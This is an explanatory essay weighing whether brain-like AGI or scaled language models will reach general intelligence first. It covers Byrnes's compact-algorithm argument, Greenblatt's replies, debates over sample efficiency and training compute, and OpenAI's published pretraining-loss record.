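# Whether brain-like AGI would arrive before language-model-based AGI

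## Two routes to general AI and the terms of the question

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can learn and do nearly any intellectual work a capable person can, including long projects, without human intervention. Researchers disagree about which kind of system will reach AGI first. Many expect it to develop from language models, the neural networks that learn by predicting human text and power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Others think language models will fall short of AGI and that systems with a different learning algorithm, similar to the human brain's, will overtake them.

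The answer matters for planning because the routes may differ in how much warning they give, who can build AGI and which safety work applies. Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs) at a site in Texas. Few organisations can train a model at that scale, and a government can find a building of that size. By contrast, the safety researcher Steven Byrnes guesses in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that tens of thousands of actors could train a brain-like AGI once the method was known, and that it would go from seeming irrelevant to far surpassing people in two years at most. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* he adds that language models follow instructions sensibly largely because they imitate people, which a brain-like system would not do in the same way. If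 he is right, much of today's safety work focuses on language models when AGI will be a different kind of system.

### How companies build a frontier language model

A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, starts as a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, set at random. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, engineers split a vast collection of web pages, books and computer code into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then computes an error, −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually follows. Using base 2 logarithms, the error is 2 bits if p is one quarter and 1 bit if p is one half. The program then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this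 over trillions of tokens.

Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, considers next-word prediction special because doing it well takes considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar. For example, a network that reliably predicts the last line of a worked physics problem has to get the physics right somehow.

A pretrained network will continue any text in any style, which makes it a poor assistant. So the company fine-tunes it on demonstrations, which are example requests paired with good answers, using much the same training method. Pretraining and this fine-tuning are both imitation learning, since the network is trained to match what some demonstrator produced. Companies usually add a round of reinforcement learning, in which the system learns from rewards that follow its own actions. Here, the reward reflects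 which of several answers human raters prefer. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), dates this step and the resulting chatbots to 2022.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses no human rater. The training program gives the model a task with an answer that software can check, such as a mathematics problem or a piece of code that must pass tests, and the model makes many attempts. In one common scheme, each attempt's score is its reward minus the average reward of its group. If a success earns 1, a failure earns 0, and 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success scores +0.75 and each failure −0.25. The program then makes the choices in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failures less likely. An attempt can earn full reward without resembling anything a person wrote, which is why RLVR has become one of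 the main points of contention between the two camps. OpenAI attributes Astra's abilities to large-scale pretraining combined with reinforcement learning on increasingly long tasks, according to Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*.

After that the company fixes the weights and deploys the model, which generally does not go on learning. *The Future of Everything is Lies, I Guess*, by the programmer aphyr, explains how chatbots compensate for this. A chatbot can refer to something the user said an hour ago because the software feeds the whole conversation back into the model at every turn. For longer memory, the software has the model write a summary and includes it in later inputs. Agents, which are systems that carry out tasks, add a loop. A program sends the model its instructions and a record of events so far, and the model outputs a command (search the web, run this code, click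 that button). The program executes the command, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. An agent may also keep files of notes between jobs.

This surrounding software greatly affects what a model can do. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, a test built from unfamiliar game-like environments, but it ran the model inside its own software. Franzen notes that conventional runs of frontier models scored far lower. A month earlier, the chipmaker NVIDIA had reported a perfect score on the test's public set with an elaborate agent system. Judging the language-model route by the bare network would therefore be odd. A question on the prediction market Manifold, *Will tweaking current Large Language Models*, adopts a workable rule that a system can include added memory, extra models for images and programs that split a request into parts, and still count so long as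 the language model remains its core. On the same principle, language-model-based AGI is AGI whose abilities rest on a network pretrained on human text and other recorded data, together with whatever engineers add afterwards.

### What "brain-like" means

Brain-like AGI would use the same kind of learning and planning algorithm as the human brain, whether its makers took that algorithm from neuroscience or discovered it independently. Nobody has built one or knows the algorithm in detail. Byrnes describes it as a yet-to-be-invented form of model-based reinforcement learning. One of his examples, a person learning to operate an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot, illustrates its parts.

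The person pushes a lever, expecting the arm to rise, but it swings left. That mismatch corrects the person's world model, a learned model that predicts what will happen next, including after a given action. The correction carries over to tomorrow's session. This is continual learning, which means lasting improvement from new experience without loss of old abilities. Before the next move, the person uses model-based planning, imagining a few ways to push the levers, predicting where each would leave the arm, and picking the one that looks best.

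The brain supplies its own standard for what counts as "best." Byrnes places the source of reward in the hypothalamus and brainstem, regions deep in the brain that also govern hunger and pain, and he thinks all human wants trace back to it, including curiosity and the wish for justice. In RLVR, by contrast, reward comes from checking answers against a key. In a brain-like machine, programmers would have to write the equivalent reward code, and much would depend on it. Byrnes's revised introduction gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program that plans with a learned model. If its reward were always zero, its moves would stay random forever.

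Scientists dispute parts of this picture. Byrnes thinks the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, learns nearly everything from scratch, and he acknowledges that most evolutionary psychologists would disagree. If they are right, an engineer would have to reproduce much of the brain's inherited structure as well as its learning rule, and the route would be longer than Byrnes supposes. The definition covers either case.

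Brain-like AGI is different from two similar-sounding projects, whole-brain emulation and neuromorphic chips. Whole-brain emulation would copy a particular brain closely enough to produce a program that behaves, in the words of *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, "truly as a human", even over long periods. Brain-like AGI needs the brain's principles but not any individual's wiring. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, distinguished emulation from AGI built loosely on the brain's principles and from AGI built from the ground up. He called the loosely brain-based kind "neuromorphic", a word that engineers now mostly use for chips with circuits that mimic neurons. Those chips can run algorithms quite unlike the brain's, and Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to run on ordinary graphics processors.

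### How the choice of definition changes the answer

If AGI means a system that outperforms most people on tasks that can be done on paper, language models have already reached it first. OpenAI reports that Astra scores 96% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems. Most people would do very poorly on both.

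Byrnes uses another test, under which an AGI could write a business plan, found a company and grow it over some years to $1 billion a year in revenue, all without human help. In 2025 he judged existing systems nowhere near this, and no AI has done it since. Under his definition neither route has reached AGI yet, even though the facts about the models are the same under both definitions.

Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, has declared AGI achieved, R&D World reports, but he meant an agent that makes a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like NVIDIA at zero.

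Chapin Lenthall-Cleary objected in reply to Byrnes that very few humans could pass the billion-dollar test, so almost everyone would fail to qualify as a general intelligence. This is a fair objection to how hard the test is, but it doesn't affect the test's purpose, which is to find out whether a system can keep a long project going when nobody is there to assign the next task or notice that the last one went wrong. Ordinary people do this when they run a shop or finish a dissertation. The definition of AGI at the start of this section therefore keeps the long projects and the absence of help, but requires only the competence of a capable person.

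Other definitions fall in between. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", a definition that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, lists alongside several others. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) takes the well-educated adult as its standard and scores systems across ten areas of cognition; GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Agüera y Arcas thinks AGI arrived with the early language models because he distinguishes generality from skill. Those models were general even though they were barely articulate, while a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. Johnson reports that four professors at the University of California San Diego have also argued, in a comment for *Nature*, that AGI is already here.

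Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters at Astra's launch in September 2026 that he personally believes AGI has arrived. At the same briefing, his colleague Mia Glaese said she expected people to hand Astra much more complex work, "with humans directing the work at a much higher level". Ben Goertzel, who helped to establish AGI as a field of research, told Musser that he could do everything Astra does, only more slowly. He meant this as a criticism, but matching Goertzel would more than meet the definition used here, which sets the standard at a capable person. However, neither he nor Glaese describes a system that could do the whole job without a human directing it, so which route will reach AGI first remains an open question.

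### Three questions that often run together

People debating this tend to merge three questions: whether language models will reach AGI, what would replace them if they do not, and whether the replacement would come from neuroscience. A person can answer each one without answering the others.

Even the question about language models is ambiguous. In June 2025 traders on Manifold's *Are LLMs capable of reaching AGI?* put the chance at 74%. But the market's criterion is whether any architecture exists that would count as both a language model and an AGI, given all the computing power in the world. Traders complained in the comments that it could hardly ever resolve to "no". A language model might be capable of AGI in that sense, and an approach that needs less computing power could still get there first.

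A brain-like algorithm is one of several candidates to replace language models. The successor might be another form of machine learning that no animal uses, or it might contain a language model, as a reply to *Foom and Doom 1* points out. Doubts about language models therefore only partly support the brain-like route. Someone who gives a 50% chance that another kind of system reaches AGI before language models do, and a 40% chance that such a system would work like a brain, should give brain-like AGI a 20% chance of coming first (0.5 × 0.4).

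The role of neuroscience does not affect that sum, because the definition depends on how the system works, regardless of where the idea came from. It does affect timing and where to look for early signs. If the algorithm has to come from the study of brains, progress in mapping and recording neurons matters a great deal. If a machine-learning researcher stumbled on it instead, there might be no such signs.

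Brockman and Agüera y Arcas think language models are already AGI. Byrnes thinks they never will be, and expects AGI to use the brain's algorithm instead. He imagines that researchers who publish experiments on toy models will discover this algorithm, using existing neuroscience papers to overcome the remaining obstacles. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, also wants agents that learn continuously from their own experience, and has co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build them. He thinks language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. In Alexander's summary of two other well-known sceptics' views, Yann LeCun thinks the first AGI may still use deep learning (the training of many-layered networks) without being a language model, while Gary Marcus expects deep learning combined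 with something else.

Alexander objects when people conclude from such scepticism, as they often do, that AGI must be far off. The transformer, the network design behind language models, dates only from 2017, and an advance of similar size could come soon. Some of the sceptics' own forecasts support his point. Byrnes tentatively guesses that brain-like superintelligence is 5 to 25 years away. The Information reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, expects an AI that learns as well as a person in 5 to 20 years.

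## The case that a brain-like algorithm will come first

Byrnes made his case for the brain-like route in *Foom & Doom 1*, published in June 2025 with a note added in July 2026. He estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance expect language models to lead smoothly to superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in nearly every domain. He expects superintelligence to come from a different algorithm, after a discovery that a small group could make with little money and almost no public warning.

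### An algorithm small enough for the genome

Byrnes points out that an algorithm for general intelligence already exists, because people have one. The genome has to specify that algorithm, and the genome is small. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a June 2026 essay critical of Byrnes, gives the genome's length as roughly 3 billion base pairs, only a fraction of which concern the brain. At two bits per base pair, the whole genome comes to about 750 megabytes.

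Little evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet people invented farming, computers and rocket ships with the same brain design, though none of these had any obvious connection to life on the African savannah. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes concludes that these abilities come mostly from a general and fairly compact method of learning. He calls it a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and places it in the cortex, which he describes as 100 million repeating units, each with about six layers, that start out random and learn. Dozens of theories of what the layers do disagree with one another. He says somebody could turn a correct and complete theory into a program that sees, talks and runs companies, whereas the existing simulations are only toy models.

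This shows that some algorithm works, but the algorithm might resemble the ones engineers already use. Several commenters on *Foom & Doom 1* made this point. One cited the neuroscientist Beren Millidge's view that machine-learning models already capture much of how the cortex works. Another, who had built models of the basal ganglia (structures deep beneath the cortex), thought the cortex does roughly what a transformer does, and that language models mainly lack an equivalent of the regions below it. If so, AGI would be a language model with some additions, and the language-model route would get there first. Byrnes thinks instead that AI companies already know about the brain's other components, and that the cortex is the part they are missing.

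The last step in his argument is that language models are the wrong class of algorithm and will never reach AGI, even with other kinds of data, RLVR or better surrounding software. In *Foom & Doom 1* he writes, "That's my belief, which I won't argue for here." He defends part of it in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, which argues that a model can't learn how to learn continually through imitation learning.

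The order of arrival depends more on whether language models can reach AGI than on anything about the brain. In mid-2025, Byrnes estimated that brain-like AGI was 5 to 25 years away, or between about 2030 and 2050, and he doubts that anyone will succeed sooner. If language models can reach AGI by 2032, they will probably get there first even if he is right about the cortex.

### How much computation it would need

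Byrnes guesses that a single consumer gaming GPU could train a human-level AGI from scratch. He bases this on his view of what the brain computes, which he sets out in another post. *Foom & Doom 1* also gives a figure to check this against, 1,000 times less training computation than companies were using for language models in 2022. OpenAI's GPT-4, trained mostly in that year, took about 2 × 10^25 arithmetic operations, and a thousandth of that is about 2 × 10^22.

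Ten data-centre chips that each do 10^15 operations a second would take about 23 days to do these 2 × 10^22 operations. One chip doing 10^14 a second, a reasonable figure for a gaming card, would take over six years.

The first result fits Byrnes's own estimates fairly well. He expects researchers to use about ten of NVIDIA's H100 chips and to reach adult human level in perhaps a couple of weeks. The second result doesn't fit his estimate that a single consumer card might take "many months". In ten months at 10^14 operations a second, a training run could perform only about 2.6 × 10^21 operations, nearly 8,000 times fewer than GPT-4's. So either the card must be several times faster than assumed here, or the algorithm must need several times less computation than his H100 estimate allows.

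This matters little for his policy conclusion, because ten H100s are cheap to rent and nearly impossible to track. The conclusion would hold even if the estimate were considerably higher. A commenter under *Foom & Doom 1* put the computation in a human lifetime at very roughly 3 × 10^23 operations, 15 times Byrnes's figure, and priced it at $200,000. Ten chips would need most of a year to do that much computation, but thousands of organisations could afford more than ten.

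### From useless to superhuman

Byrnes expects brain-like AI to need only 0 to 30 person-years of research to go from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence. By his estimate, researchers in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario based on language models, spend millions of person-years making the same progress. *Foom & Doom 1* gives two calendar years as an upper limit for this transition, and Byrnes does not rule out a single training run completing it within a week.

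Byrnes's reason is that the two kinds of system start differently. A language model becomes useful early because it gets human knowledge by imitating text. Byrnes thinks it then reaches a limit, because text contains only what people already know, and he does not expect RLVR to raise that limit much. A brain-like system lacks this head start, but people do not learn only by imitation. A person who hears a baffling remark usually asks what it means, whereas a language model in pretraining would learn to produce the same remark in the same context. Children who grow up without a grammatical language create one, as with Nicaraguan Sign Language.

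A system that learns like this has to build its understanding from nothing, and for a long time language models will do everything it can do, only better, so hardly anyone will pay attention to it. Byrnes argues that by the time it does valuable intellectual work that language models cannot, it will already have overcome every obstacle to superintelligence he can think of. Its developers can then add neurons, speed it up, copy it and merge what the copies learn.

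He compares this to AlphaZero, a program from Google's DeepMind that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, with no human games to copy. It takes a lot of work to get such a program to the level of a skilled player, but after that it needs little more than extra training to become far better than any human.

### Greenblatt's reply

In the first reply to *Foom & Doom 1*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt mainly disputes how quickly AI would improve. He says that before anyone has the complete method, people will have a weaker version, which they will run on very large clusters and combine with language models to get results sooner. He expects someone to automate big parts of AI research this way more than a year before a gaming card can train a superintelligence. He also doubts that a method with a simple core can be developed quickly, since today's language models took many years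 to develop even though a 30-page guide could convey their core.

Greenblatt bases a second argument on Go. Programs took years to pass through the human range, and versions that relied on imitation and human rules of thumb got reasonably close to good players. He estimates how much more computation AlphaZero needs to go from the level of a skilled human to a strongly superhuman one, measuring skill in standard deviations (SD) among human players. A skilled player is 2 SD above the median and a strongly superhuman program is 7.5 SD above it, so the program has to gain 5.5 SD. If ten times the computation adds 4 SD, the program needs 10^(5.5/4), or about 24, times as much. If it adds only 2 SD, the program needs about 560 times as much. Greenblatt settles on 30 to 300 times.

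He bases his faster rate on AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, it went from about the level of the thousandth-best human player to somewhat better than the best. He cautions that comparing two moments within a run can make progress look faster than it is.

Whether a 300-fold increase in computation would slow anyone down depends on how much the first skilled version needs. If that version trains on ten chips in 23 days, as Byrnes's figure implies, the increase would require 3,000 chips for the same 23 days. OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips for GPT-6 Astra. If the first version already needs a cluster of that size, the same increase would require 30 million chips or years of work on efficiency. The dispute about speed therefore depends on the computation estimate, which Byrnes explicitly declines to defend in the post.

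Byrnes doubts that mixing in imitation would help. In the replies under *Foom & Doom 1*, he imagines a module in someone's brain that makes her repeat whatever she hears in a given context, and he expects the module to interfere with her understanding. He suggests that language models are like the Go programs before AlphaGo, and that the new method is like AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt answered that Byrnes concedes a lot with this comparison, because it implies that language models will automate a substantial share of human work first, and that the new method will then need a year or two and vast computing resources to overtake the best humans, far more than a small group with a few chips would have.

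Another commenter argued that evolution proceeds by small steps that each have to be useful, so the brain's algorithm might consist of, say, 20 separate innovations. Engineers who had found only some of them would then have a mediocre or very expensive AGI for a while. Byrnes agrees that brain-like AI will work badly before it works well, but he thinks the bad versions will do nothing that language models can't, so nobody will be impressed until the work is nearly finished. Someone else added that engineers who copy a finished machine need not follow the order in which it was invented. For example, a steam engine copied part by part may not run until the last part is in.

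In 2025, Greenblatt gave about a 3% chance that a small team with less computing power than 32 H100s would take a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, ahead of any larger group. He was far less sure which method would come first. If AGI arrives before 2035, he gave a 65% chance that scaled language models would be the key method, and could not imagine going above 90% or below 30%. That leaves 35% for all other methods. He gave brain-like AGI less than half of the probability he assigned to methods very different from language models, so its share is under 18%.

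### Whether people really learn from less data

Many people think a better algorithm exists because humans seem to need so little data. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* collects the usual comparisons. A teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours, while companies train self-driving systems on billions of miles. A 12-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, while a frontier model trains on tens of trillions of tokens. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, learned from about 18 years of human games and then 13,300 years of play against itself.

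According to the essay, most of these comparisons are unfair. The teenager has spent nearly two decades seeing, moving and dealing with people before the first driving lesson. In 2018 Dubey and colleagues showed how much such background helps by redrawing a simple platform game so that its objects no longer looked like what they were. With the main visual cues hidden, players took more than 20 minutes to finish a game that otherwise took under two.

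Children also take in far more than words. The essay estimates that the eyes send the brain about 12 million bits of distinct information a second. Over the 2 × 10^8 seconds that a 12-year-old has been awake, this adds up to 2.4 × 10^15 bits, around 15 times the information in a 40-trillion-token text collection.

Byrnes objected in the comments that people blind from birth are as capable as sighted people, even though vision, as he recalls, supplies more than 99% of sensory data. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* makes a similar point about deaf and blind people. If Byrnes's percentage is right, a blind child would receive at most about a seventh as much information as the text collection holds, so sensory data could not explain the gap. But *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* guesses that the other senses together supply roughly as much data as vision. If so, a blind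 child still receives far more information than the language model. Both figures are rough guesses.

The essay's other large factor is size. The brain has around 150 trillion synapses, while rumour gives Anthropic's Claude Mythos about 10 trillion weights, and larger networks generally need less data to reach the same performance. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted this relationship in 2022 with a formula of the form

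L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the prediction error, N the number of weights, D the amount of data, and the other letters are constants. A bigger network shrinks only the term with N in it. Even an infinitely large one would keep the error that comes from having little data, so size alone cannot explain how a child manages with so few words. The child must also have richer data, better starting assumptions or a better learning rule.

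Byrnes says he used the driving example to make a narrower point than the one the essay attributes to him. Nobody today can take a general learning program, give it the equivalent of 18 years of videos, books and virtual worlds, and then teach it to drive in 30 hours. He argues that if this were possible, somebody would have done it, since it would be much easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

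The essay agreed that a few algorithmic ideas are still missing, but gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, a program that learns video games with a world model, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. That version would not fit on a car's computer, because Tesla's Hardware 4 has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion weights. Two years is less experience than a teenager has had, but all of it would be driving, so success would not show that general experience carries over to a new skill in the way Byrnes describes.

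The essay makes a stronger case against the idea that AGI would need little computation. Most of its remedies, such as practising inside a world model or replaying old experience, save data by using more computation. It concludes that training an AGI would probably take at least 1,000 times more computation than the best consumer GPU can offer. Byrnes replied that his low estimate comes from what he thinks the brain is computing, and that sample efficiency was never his main reason for it. The essay therefore removes one possible argument for the gaming-card figure but doesn't refute the figure itself.

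*Human-like Neural Nets By Catapulting* proposes a way to get both savings at once. It suggests that brains may be very large networks trained unusually aggressively, which perform poorly until late in training and then generalise well. If so, a different training regime might make ordinary neural networks much more efficient. Companies have had little reason to look for such a regime while data was plentiful. Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, thinks it unclear whether training has become much more sample-efficient in recent years, and suspects that companies have mostly broadened and improved the data.

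### How quickly engineers perfect a new method

Greenblatt's slower timetable depends on inefficiency holding the new method back after it first shows promise. Early versions might need 1,000 times more computation than a human brain performs in a lifetime, and engineers would have to reduce that.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes disputes two estimates of how quickly language models have become more efficient. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that the training computation needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. Byrnes thinks better learning algorithms have improved efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, apart from the transformer itself and a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and data. He attributes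 much of the remaining improvement to better data, tuning for particular hardware and the transformer's growing advantage at larger scales.

As a check, Byrnes uses nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. Training nanochat costs $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2, a 600-fold saving. He suggests this could be the product of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 8 from better data, 2.5 from optimisation and 5 from the learning algorithm.

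If engineers get close to the limit of a method soon after they adopt it, a brain-like system would not have to go through a long series of improvements. Byrnes's July 2026 note in *Foom & Doom 1* adds that where language models did improve over a long period, it was because they depend on data and computation, and that a brain-like system would not share this dependence.

The evidence on language models is mixed. Byrnes relies on *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, which found that most of the innovations it tested gave less than a tenfold gain combined, and that most of the total gain came from changes whose benefit grows with scale. A commenter under *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* objected that the study covers only a handful of more than 40 innovations, and that one it omits, a training method called Muon, roughly doubles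 efficiency by itself.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a much higher estimate. It predicts that the computation needed to match an earlier model's capability will fall perhaps 20-fold over the next year, with a range from 2-fold to 200-fold. The estimates differ partly because they count different things. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* includes better data under software progress, while Byrnes's factor of ten leaves it out.

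Byrnes says that he has no experience of training language models and that the analogy is not strong evidence either way. By his dating, language models took five years to get from their beginnings in 2018 to GPT-4, even though he thinks the learning algorithm changed little. He attributes the delay to companies having to build huge data centres and train many experts. A brain-like system would avoid that delay only if it needed little computation, so this argument also depends on the gaming-card estimate.

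### "Someone would have found it already"

Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that a far more powerful AI method could exist even though companies have spent billions of dollars on AI without finding it. He concedes that very profitable technologies rarely turn up many years later than they could have, but offers a few exceptions, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. He also draws an analogy to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about a function that encodes the prime numbers. Nobody has proved it, despite a million-dollar prize. He argues that this doesn't mean no proof exists, or that a proof must be complicated, since many elegant proofs took a lot of work to find.

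The hypothesis was still open when he wrote that. On 20 November 2026 the number theorist Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. According to Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (2026), Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea and dates the work from 6 October to 16 November.

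Byrnes's basic point still holds. Nobody found a proof for 167 years even though one existed, so a long search without success is weak evidence that there is nothing to discover. The search also ended quickly, which fits his argument. As late as August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described an attempt in which Claude failed to prove the hypothesis, though it made progress on a related problem.

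The proof gives less support to the idea of a simple core. A prose version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Maier reports that nobody, including Alpöge, can yet explain the argument from beginning to end. Alpöge expects others to simplify it greatly. Unless they do, the Riemann hypothesis is a hard problem with an enormously complicated solution, and a missing algorithm that complicated would take far more than 30 person-years to build.

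The proof also came from a language model, the kind of system that Byrnes expects to stop short of AGI. In *Foom & Doom 1* he predicted that language models would remain research aids, like programming tools and search engines, but one supplied the central idea for proving the Riemann hypothesis, which he had chosen as his example of a hard discovery. However, Claude had an exact statement to prove and software that could check every step. Nobody has an equally precise statement of what a brain-like learning algorithm must do, so proving the Riemann hypothesis does not show that a language model could find that algorithm.

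## The case that scaled language models will come first

Language models already do paid professional work, and one supplied the central idea for a famous proof. People who expect them to reach AGI first point out that no other kind of system does comparable work. They argue that this lead is large, that the trends behind it have not stopped, and that companies can build new ideas into the models as they find them. Their case depends most on the trends, because a lead matters little if progress is about to stall.

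### What a scaling law predicts

A scaling law is a fitted formula for how a model's prediction error, or loss, falls as computation, data or model size grows. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, who later co-founded Anthropic, and his colleagues estimated that loss L varied with training computation C roughly as

L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times the computation therefore multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of 11%. A hundred times as much cuts it by 21%, and halving the loss would take about a million times as much (2^20). The returns diminish steeply, but scaling was attractive because they were predictable. A company could fit the curve on small, cheap models and forecast how well a large, expensive one would predict text.

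Loss can't fall for ever, because the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022 includes a constant for error that no amount of computation removes. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list this unknown floor among the difficulties of using loss as a measure. Forecasting a model's loss also doesn't show which abilities it will have. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A company can use the formula to forecast that its next model will predict text better, but not whether that model could run a business.

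### OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of its base models, the networks after pretraining and before any later stage. Companies usually keep this figure secret. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the various methods of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large dataset.

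OpenAI tested 13 released models on a fixed sample of its own code. According to *GPT 4.5*, notes on a discussion among OpenAI researchers, they have long favoured internal code for such tests because it is not public, so a model can't have memorised it. The tests measured log-perplexity, which is the −log p error of pretraining averaged over all the tokens, with natural logarithms instead of base 2 (Raschka 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

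GPT-3.5 had a per-token loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, had a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased model reached 0.732, according to the Chinese outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). At these losses, GPT-4 gave the correct token a probability of about 40% on geometric average, and GPT-6.2 Astra gives it about 47%.

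Most of that improvement came within a year. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the record. They found that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speedup of four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

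More computation alone is unlikely to explain this. Starting from a loss of 0.90, the 2020 exponent implies that a fall of 0.022 takes about 1.6 times the computation, and a fall of 0.156 about 45 times. These estimates are rough because the exponent came from ordinary text and OpenAI measured code. But Anthropic's loss has fallen too, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish says that most Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10^26 operations to train, which is under five times GPT-4's total, and that many took far less. According to 机器之心, Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in ability to better algorithms. So "scaling" in 2026 includes a good deal of invention, all within the language-model approach.

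Some of the acceleration may not be real. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI progress, worries that the graph's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its sample is small. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens with GPT-4o. If each token now holds more text, each is harder to predict, and the figures would understate progress up to 2024. But the change in tokens wouldn't by itself produce a drop in 2026.

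Anthropic's loss was 0.279 for three successive models from June 2024 to February 2025, then fell to 0.250 in April 2026 and 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November. Techkoll reports that METR thinks this also shows a faster fall in 2026, though less clearly. The two companies used different test data, so only the shapes of their loss curves can be compared.

Pachocki expects language models to gain further transformative abilities when their log-perplexity falls to about 0.68 to 0.70. If log-perplexity kept falling at its 2026 rate, OpenAI's released models would reach 0.70 around April 2027.

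### Loss misses much of the progress

OpenAI's pretraining had nearly plateaued, although Raschka argued through 2025 against the idea of a pretraining plateau. Mowshowitz observes that the base models of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, scored about the same, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from later training and reasoning. Anyone who predicted in 2023 that OpenAI's pretraining would soon stall was roughly right, but its models kept improving.

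机器之心's figures for OpenAI's models show that the two are only loosely related. The right-hand column is Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one scale.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

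OpenAI used reinforcement learning to get from GPT-4o to o3, gaining 22 points with almost no change in loss. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but was less capable. Kaplan (2026) stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on the reinforcement-learning stage.

Capability can also improve without a change in loss, which should temper excitement about the sevenfold figure. METR found no break in capability indexes matching the one in OpenAI's loss. Techkoll reports that this may be because models also differ in how well they use a longer written answer, which raises benchmark scores without changing loss. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that among models whose weights anyone can download, capability at a given loss rises about half as fast as the best models' capability does overall (95% interval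 35% to 75%). If that is also true at the leading companies, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, stopping pretraining altogether would only halve the rate of progress.

### Tests of what the models can do

In November 2026, Epoch AI found that the top score on its public Epoch Capabilities Index had been climbing about 14 points a year since September 2024, roughly twice the earlier rate. The rise sped up around the time OpenAI introduced reasoning models. Claude Fable 5.2 set the record in November with a score of 174, five points above the previous best.

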